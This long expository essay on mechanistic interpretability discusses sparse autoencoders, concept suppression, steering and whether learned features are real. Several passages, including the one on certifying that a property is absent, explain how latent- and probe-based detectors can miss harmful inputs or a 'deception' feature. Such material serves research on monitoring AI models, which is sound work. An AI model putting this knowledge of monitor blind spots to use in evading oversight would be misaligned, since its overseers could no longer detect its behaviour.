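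A neuron can have an AUROC of 0.988 for a phrase and still not be a detector for it. If its activations on the phrase and on other tokens follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 95% of the phrase's occurrences also flags about 6% of other tokens. For a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, this produces more than 6,000 false positives for every correct detection. A high AUROC shows that the neuron can rank examples in a balanced test set, but it doesn't justify naming the neuron after the phrase.

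### Switching off one concept

Control is a harder test than prediction, because a unit that predicts a concept well may also contribute to many others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how well each unit separates concepts and then tried to remove one concept at a time. They used Gemma 2 2B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their five datasets label words by part of speech or type of name, and texts by topic, emotion or category.

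For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations on each of $k$ concepts. Write $f_i$ for the distribution on concept $i$, $M$ for the average of all $k$ distributions, and $H$ for entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The separability score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. A simple on-off unit that fires on 80% of sports articles and 20% of business articles scores $\sqrt{1-0.72}\approx0.53$. Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over all units in a layer, with these results for Gemma:

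| Units | L0 | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | DBpedia category | Type of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, about 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, about 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, about 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
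| SAE, about 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scores higher than the original coordinates. But these coordinates come from a transformer block's output vector, where no nonlinear function favours the axes, so the table provides little evidence about the MLP neurons that Arora's group used. The score is also automatically 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A latent that fires on only one text meets that condition whatever it represents, which may inflate the scores of larger and sparser dictionaries.

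In the table, the sparser of two dictionaries of the same size always scores higher. Fereidouni and colleagues reported exceptions in the paper's first version, from 2025. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the score fell by 18% when L0 dropped from 116 to 55. On longer film reviews from IMDB, it fell by 11.5% when L0 dropped from 48 to 15. In the published version, they replaced both datasets and removed the claim that greater sparsity can lower the score.

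To remove a concept, the researchers compared full suppression, which sets all the strongly associated units to zero, with several kinds of partial suppression. Their own method looks at each activation and estimates the probability $\pi$ that it came from the target concept rather than one of the others. It then multiplies the activation by $1-\pi$, so values typical of the target almost disappear and values typical of other concepts stay nearly unchanged. They scored each method by how much more accuracy and confidence the model lost on the target concept than on the others. They also measured the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. These are the results for news topics in Gemma, using the larger SAE with an L0 of 93:

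| Units and method | Extra accuracy lost on target | Extra confidence lost on target | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates, full | 0.096 | 0.080 | 16.9 |
| Original coordinates, partial | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.39 |
| SAE latents, full | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.76 |
| SAE latents, partial | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.23 |

Switching latents off completely lowered the model's confidence on every topic almost equally, although it looked as selective as partial suppression when judged by accuracy alone. On parts of speech, it reduced accuracy by 68 percentage points for both the target and the others. Across the Gemma experiments, SAE latents beat the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons under partial suppression but in only 19 of 40 under full suppression. A latent's label would be the same in both cases. The difference came from a detailed record of how strongly the latent fires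 for each concept, which is much harder to read than a label.

The side effects were worse in the second model. Partially suppressing news topics raised perplexity by 4.24 with the SAE and by 0.18 with the original coordinates, and the pattern was similar on the other four datasets. The SAE usually gave more selective control over the classification but did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

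Better separability didn't reliably mean better control either. Across both models and all datasets, the separability score correlated with the selectivity of partial suppression at 0.77. But when the researchers applied their own method to two Gemma dictionaries of the same size, it removed the target more selectively with the less sparse dictionary in seven of ten comparisons, even though that dictionary had lower separability.

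The study didn't compare latents with a direction learned from labels, which is the usual baseline for steering a model. Smith and colleagues cite negative results by Wu and colleagues on steering and by Farrell and colleagues on making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. They also cite a success by Karvonen and colleagues, who used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues regard regular expressions as an unusually simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

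### Dictionary size and the task

No dictionary size is best for all of these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made relatively little difference to classification, while a higher L0 helped. In Fereidouni's experiments, the larger dictionary had higher separability in every comparison at similar sparsity, but it suppressed concepts more selectively in only seven of the ten comparisons when selectivity was measured by accuracy. Larger dictionaries also reconstruct activations better, as the stitching experiments on GPT-2 showed, but they have more absorption, which makes their general latents worse detectors.

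Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the size of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from about 32,000 latents to a million. The share of neurons with at least one matching latent rose from 78% to 93% at about 256,000 latents and then levelled off, so the latents added beyond that point must represent something other than further neurons. In the largest transcoder, about 22,000 latents had a close match in a second training run, and fewer than half of these were copies of neurons. This goes against the paper's claim that only the copies recur across runs.

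The best sparsity also depends on the task, since the high L0 that suited classification gave the lowest separability. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness, so it is safest to test several sizes and sparsities on validation data for the task.

### Suggesting explanations and ruling them out

An imperfect unit is good enough for forming hypotheses, because researchers can check each hypothesis by other means. For example, the DeepMind team found a latent for question marks among those that best separated harmful from harmless requests, which led them to discover that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before comparing the methods, and the corrections also helped the linear probe. The latent might have missed some questions, but this didn't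 matter because anyone could confirm the pattern by reading the data.

Even here, latents may not be necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Marks has suggested another use for latents, which is removing a known concept from a classifier when researchers have no labels that isolate it. His example is a classifier that should predict people's professions from short biographies but has learned to rely on gender, because the two coincide in its training data. A person can read descriptions of the latents the classifier depends on and delete the latents about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the example less impressive. A commenter also asked whether, in practice, researchers could simply collect the missing labels, and the case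 for latents is strongest where they can't.

Certifying that a property is absent is far more demanding. Suppose that a detector catches a share $r$ of harmful cases and finds none in $N$ random inputs. If the true rate of harmful cases is $p$, the chance of finding none is about $e^{-prN}$. This falls below 5% when

$$p>\frac{3}{rN}.$$

If a detector that catches a fraction $r$ = 0.5 of harmful inputs flags none in a million, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than six inputs in a million are harmful. But this requires knowing $r$ for the kind of harmful input that actually occurs. Absorption makes a latent miss particular kinds of input every time, as the S latent misses "short". For such inputs $r$ is zero, so no number of tests can put an upper limit on how common they are.

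A property may also have no latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial dataset. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but if a dictionary has gaps that large, the lack of a latent labelled "deception" doesn't show that the model has no feature for it. Linear probes don't solve this problem, because they need examples of the property to learn from, and a probe may fail only because the network represents the property in a way that a linear classifier can't read.

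## Whether any level of description is the real one

A unit can be useful for detecting or changing something without being one of the network's own parts, so success at these tasks doesn't settle whether the network has such parts. Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing the parts would be. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary or a component of a circuit. The paper attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

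*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the confusion to a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *content* of a representation is what it is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its *vehicle* is the part of the system that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction. A network that represents the time of day as a position on a circle has a definite content, but no direction in the circle's plane is more basic than the others. A network could therefore represent a definite set of properties without having a definite set of units.

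There are four main positions on whether it has such a set:

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is one true set of features | Good enough methods converge on the same units and eventually stop finding new ones | A mechanism that clearly does something but doesn't break down into such units |
| Several levels are real together | Later layers use both the general property and the specific ones | The specific units have no effects of their own, or have none in common |
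| The level depends on the purpose | Different tasks favour different units | One dictionary does best at every task, including tasks its designers never considered |
| Much of the structure comes from the data or the method | The units change with the method, and similar ones appear even without a trained network | Very different methods find the same units, but only in trained networks, and the units have the expected effects |

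### One true set of features

Williams and colleagues find the first position in the wording of two reviews of the field. Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe searching for "the true, disentangled features". Sharkey and colleagues (2025) write about "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor that goes back to Plato and to the idea that the world divides into natural kinds. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features is a mathematical version of this position.

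Lewis Smith was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he wrote *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong hypothesis is that everything a network computes works this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and one could make the network safe by checking every item. Smith thinks both assumptions are probably false.

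One difficulty is deciding which concepts are simple. A greyhound is a kind of dog, but neither "greyhound" nor "dog" is obviously the basic concept. Another difficulty is that a unit may have a clear function without corresponding to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but it would be hard to work out what that variable does from a list of inputs on which its value was high.

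Smith also argues, following Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation", that a system can know something without having a unit for it. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no variable that holds the reason for its choice. Explaining a network by its features also leaves open how it computes those features. If a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, we still need to know how that feature works, and one that detects Arabic letters works very differently from one that is sensitive to grammar. In a later review of his own post, Smith called this regress probably fatal to the strong hypothesis and wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

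The regress counts against the claim that a list of features explains a network completely. It is weaker evidence against the claim that each layer has one correct list, since such a list could exist even if researchers also had to explain how the network computes each item. Smith finds this claim easier to defend if the units don't have to be understandable, though he doubts that version too.

He told a commenter that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a set of features that a wide or well-tuned SAE should converge on, and that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Song and colleagues have since recovered known features from artificial data, but SAEs trained on language models share only some of their features.

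When commenters asked what would refute the hypothesis, Smith cited evidence that one-dimensional features can't account for everything. For example, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. A defender could reply that the circle is a single feature with two dimensions. Broadening the definition of a feature in this way is reasonable, but if the definition expands to cover every exception, no observation can count against the hypothesis.

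*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) points out that there is always a third direction between any two, but nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning. This suggests another test. If a network has a definite list of features, most directions between them should mean nothing in particular. That may be true of salt and air conditioning, but when a network represents the time of day as a circle, every direction between two times on the circle stands for another time.

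### Several levels at once

In biology, explanations at different levels can all be correct. The firing of a nerve cell may be a simple step in one explanation, while another describes how channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane produce the firing. Williams and colleagues argue that neither level is more real, and that feature splitting looks like a problem only if we assume a network has a single correct decomposition. On this view, an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature can both be parts of the mechanism.

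The position needs a test, because anyone can group a network's units into larger ones. Suppose that researchers ablate the latents for $n$ dog breeds one at a time and record the change in the model's output as vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$. The share of the effect that the breeds have in common is

$$S=\frac{\left\lVert\frac1n\sum_i e_i\right\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert e_i\rVert^2}.$$

If all the effects are identical, $S$ is 1, and the model treats the breeds alike. If the effects are equally large but perpendicular, $S$ is $1/n$, or 0.1 for ten breeds, and there is no sign of a general category. A value of 0.5 would be evidence for both levels, provided the common part changes what one would expect of dogs in general, such as the probability of "leash". The ablations of the latent for "short" come closest to this, although they involved only one word, because they showed that the model uses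 the general letter-S component within a specific latent.

Grindrod raises an old objection, from Jerry Fodor's *Concepts* (1998), to breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, whatever distinguishes red from the other colours already implies being coloured, so the "coloured" part seems redundant. Dictionaries with parent and child latents have a similar difficulty. If one latent's direction represents what all dogs share and another's represents what is special about labradors, "labrador" describes the two together, and there may be no word for the second alone. This makes labelling harder, but the network can still use the second direction even if nobody can name it.

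It is also unclear whether dictionaries designed with several levels find the right ones. Grindrod examined 25 latents from a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The innermost group, which should be the most general, included a latent for error handling in just-in-time compilation, a way of running computer programs. The outermost group included one for the word "the". The sample is small and the automatic labels may be wrong, but these two latents seem to be in the wrong order.

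### A level for each purpose

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, instead of by how well they match a unique real structure. They draw on *explanatory pluralism*, the view that science often needs several models that cut across each other instead of forming a hierarchy. For example, one dictionary might sort text by topic and another by grammar.

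The finding that different tasks favour different dictionaries fits this position, but it is only weak evidence against a true set of features, since people who agree about atoms still describe a bridge in terms of beams. This position conflicts with the first position only if it adds that there is no further fact about which units are the network's own, and Leask and colleagues don't claim that.

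Results can be objective even when the level of description is chosen to suit a purpose. If the task is to find requests for weapons, the share of them that a latent catches is a matter of fact. But some purposes require a complete description, and a convenient level may not provide one. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and guaranteeing that a model represents nothing worrying would require a complete description of the model, which again raises the question of whether such a description exists.

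### Structure from the data or the method

Dorrell asks whether an SAE's odd behaviour reflects the network or a distortion caused by the SAE, and concludes that dictionaries also show "the assumptions baked into our tools". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, extend this concern to every method in the field. They want researchers to ask, before drawing any conclusion about a mechanism, how much that conclusion depends on how they measured.

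Grindrod argues by analogy that rebuilding activation vectors from latents doesn't show that the latents are units of meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. One could rebuild many words from shared strips, but would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

The analogy leaves out the main evidence for latents, which is that many of them fire on inputs with something in common. Grindrod accepts that this is suggestive. But a readable label can't settle the matter, because Gerasimov and colleagues also got well-scoring labels for latents from a GPT-2 with random weights. The trained model had far more latents that reappeared across runs than the random one, so the method and the text can't account for everything in a dictionary.

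This position is compatible with networks having features. On Dorrell's account, an SAE can also lose a general latent even though the network still has the corresponding feature. A dictionary can therefore mislead both by including units the network doesn't have and by omitting ones it does.

### Agreement between methods

Finding the same unit with several methods, or in several models, seems to be a reason to call it real, as Bricken and colleagues suggested. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. Two SAEs trained with the same loss can make the same errors, but a probe trained on labels has a different objective, so its agreement with an SAE latent is better evidence.

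Models can also agree because they were trained on similar text. Two models may both represent French, for example, because French is a distinct part of that text. This doesn't make the feature less real, but the agreement is better evidence about the text than about how either network is organised.

Researchers can also choose a level by how stable its descriptions are across seeds or during training. Hu and colleagues note that SAEs trained with different seeds may find different latents within the same region of activation space. They also cite work in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed. In both cases, the more abstract description is more stable. But stability can't be the only criterion, because a description can become more stable just by becoming vaguer. For example, a description that refers only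 to the whole activation space would be the same in every run.

A layer may have real structure even if descriptions of it disagree and it has no correct number of features. Maps of the same coast also disagree if their scales differ. One shows a smooth bay where another shows a dozen inlets, and both are accurate because smoothing the second gives the first. A finer map also gives a longer coastline because it follows more of the bends, so the coast can be real without having one correct length.

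Two maps at the same scale shouldn't put a headland in different places, but SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds often disagree in roughly this way. Some of the differences may be more like grid lines, which a mapmaker can move without changing the coast. The borders between latents that tile a circle are an example. Disagreement is evidence against the claim that a dictionary is the only correct one, and it helps to identify which of its details come from the method, but it doesn't show that the network has no structure.

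### A causal role

Causal effects are a better guide to a network's own parts than firing patterns, but Hu and colleagues warn that a unit can be causally relevant without having the role researchers assign to it. They give the example of zebra finches, whose song is disrupted immediately when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came from disturbing other circuits that the region feeds into, so it didn't show that the region produces the song.

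The absence of an effect can mislead too. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor cortex while the mouse was preparing a movement, the activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Apparently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. If two latents back each other up like this, ablating them one at a time will make both look unimportant.

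Steering is the most striking evidence that latents causally influence a model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude talked only about the bridge and claimed to be it. Grindrod calls such experiments somewhat artificial, because researchers usually have to push a latent beyond its normal range to get a noticeable effect, and often break the model. He still thinks successful steering suggests that the latent plays a causal role.

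Successful steering with a latent doesn't show that the network uses that latent as a unit. Suppose that a layer represents blue and square in perpendicular directions, and that later layers read each one separately. A latent for "blue square" adds both directions at once, so strengthening it makes the model write about blue squares, even though no part of the network uses "blue square" as a unit.

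To tell the difference, researchers could add each direction alone and then both together. If $\Delta$ is the change in some quantity in a later layer, the relevant number is

$$\Delta(\text{blue and square})-\Delta(\text{blue})-\Delta(\text{square}).$$

This number is zero if the later layer simply adds the two values. Suppose instead that a neuron there computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{blue}+\text{square}-1.5)$ and that both values start at zero. Adding 1 to either value alone leaves the neuron's output at zero, but adding 1 to both raises it to 0.5. That would be evidence that the later layer has a unit for the combination. The test isn't conclusive, because other nonlinear steps can also make the number differ from zero. Researchers would have to check that the effect is specific to blue squares.

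Failed steering is also weak evidence. A commenter on Smith's post had tested steering on a large scale, found that it worked badly for many concepts, and became more inclined to think that networks don't represent those concepts as directions. But steering can also fail because researchers found the wrong direction or steered too strongly.

### Economy of description

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that, roughly, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. Different patterns can be real in the same data, since one description may be shorter and another more accurate. This fits the view that several levels of description are real at once, and it still allows us to choose between them for a particular purpose.

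Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply the idea of real patterns to language. They think linguists have identified many of these patterns, and that anyone explaining how a brain or a language model handles language will have to use linguists' concepts or reinvent them. On this view, "grammatical subject" could be a real pattern in a model's behaviour even if no neuron or latent corresponds to it.

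An SAE's sparsity penalty isn't a good measure of how economical a description is. With three colours and three shapes, the penalty can be lower for nine latents that represent the combinations than for six that represent the separate features. But if all nine combinations are equally common, identifying the one present takes $\log_2 9\approx3.2$ bits with either dictionary, so the larger one adds three entries without shortening the description of any input.

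Smith illustrates the point with Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name. Funes loses the advantage of a number system, which can express every number by combining a few digits. A dictionary with a latent for everything would have the same fault.

There may also be no short description of a network that is accurate enough. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton's argument that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. They reject this argument, and the success of linguistics gives them some reason to. But even if they are right about grammar, other things a network does could be much harder to summarise.

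### Successful prediction

The remaining argument for calling units real is that explanations based on them make correct predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend belief in the objects of scientific theories. If electrons didn't exist, it would be a miracle that theories about them worked so well. Similarly, if explanations that mention features keep succeeding, the features are probably real. The paper grants that there may be no direct test for whether a feature exists.

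How much the argument supports depends on how researchers measure success. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq objects to the usual scores, including recovered loss. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the layer set to zero, an SAE that raises it to 2.5 has recovered 95% of the loss. But an increase of 0.5 is large for a good language model, and may be as much as the gap between that model and a far smaller one. Bushnaq suggests that an SAE could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by a fraction of a unit.

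Accurate predictions of a system's behaviour don't always reveal how it works. Smith points out that we can predict what a calculator will display by thinking of it as doing arithmetic, whatever its internal states are like. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that goal. Dennett called this way of predicting a system, by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, the *intentional stance*.

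A prediction can support a claim about internal units only if it is about the internals. Knowing arithmetic is enough to predict what a working calculator will display, but not what it will display after someone cuts a particular wire. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs, then predict where an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Such predictions could help researchers decide between a coarse dictionary and a fine one. If both predicted the results of every intervention equally well, no experiment could show that one of them was the real description.
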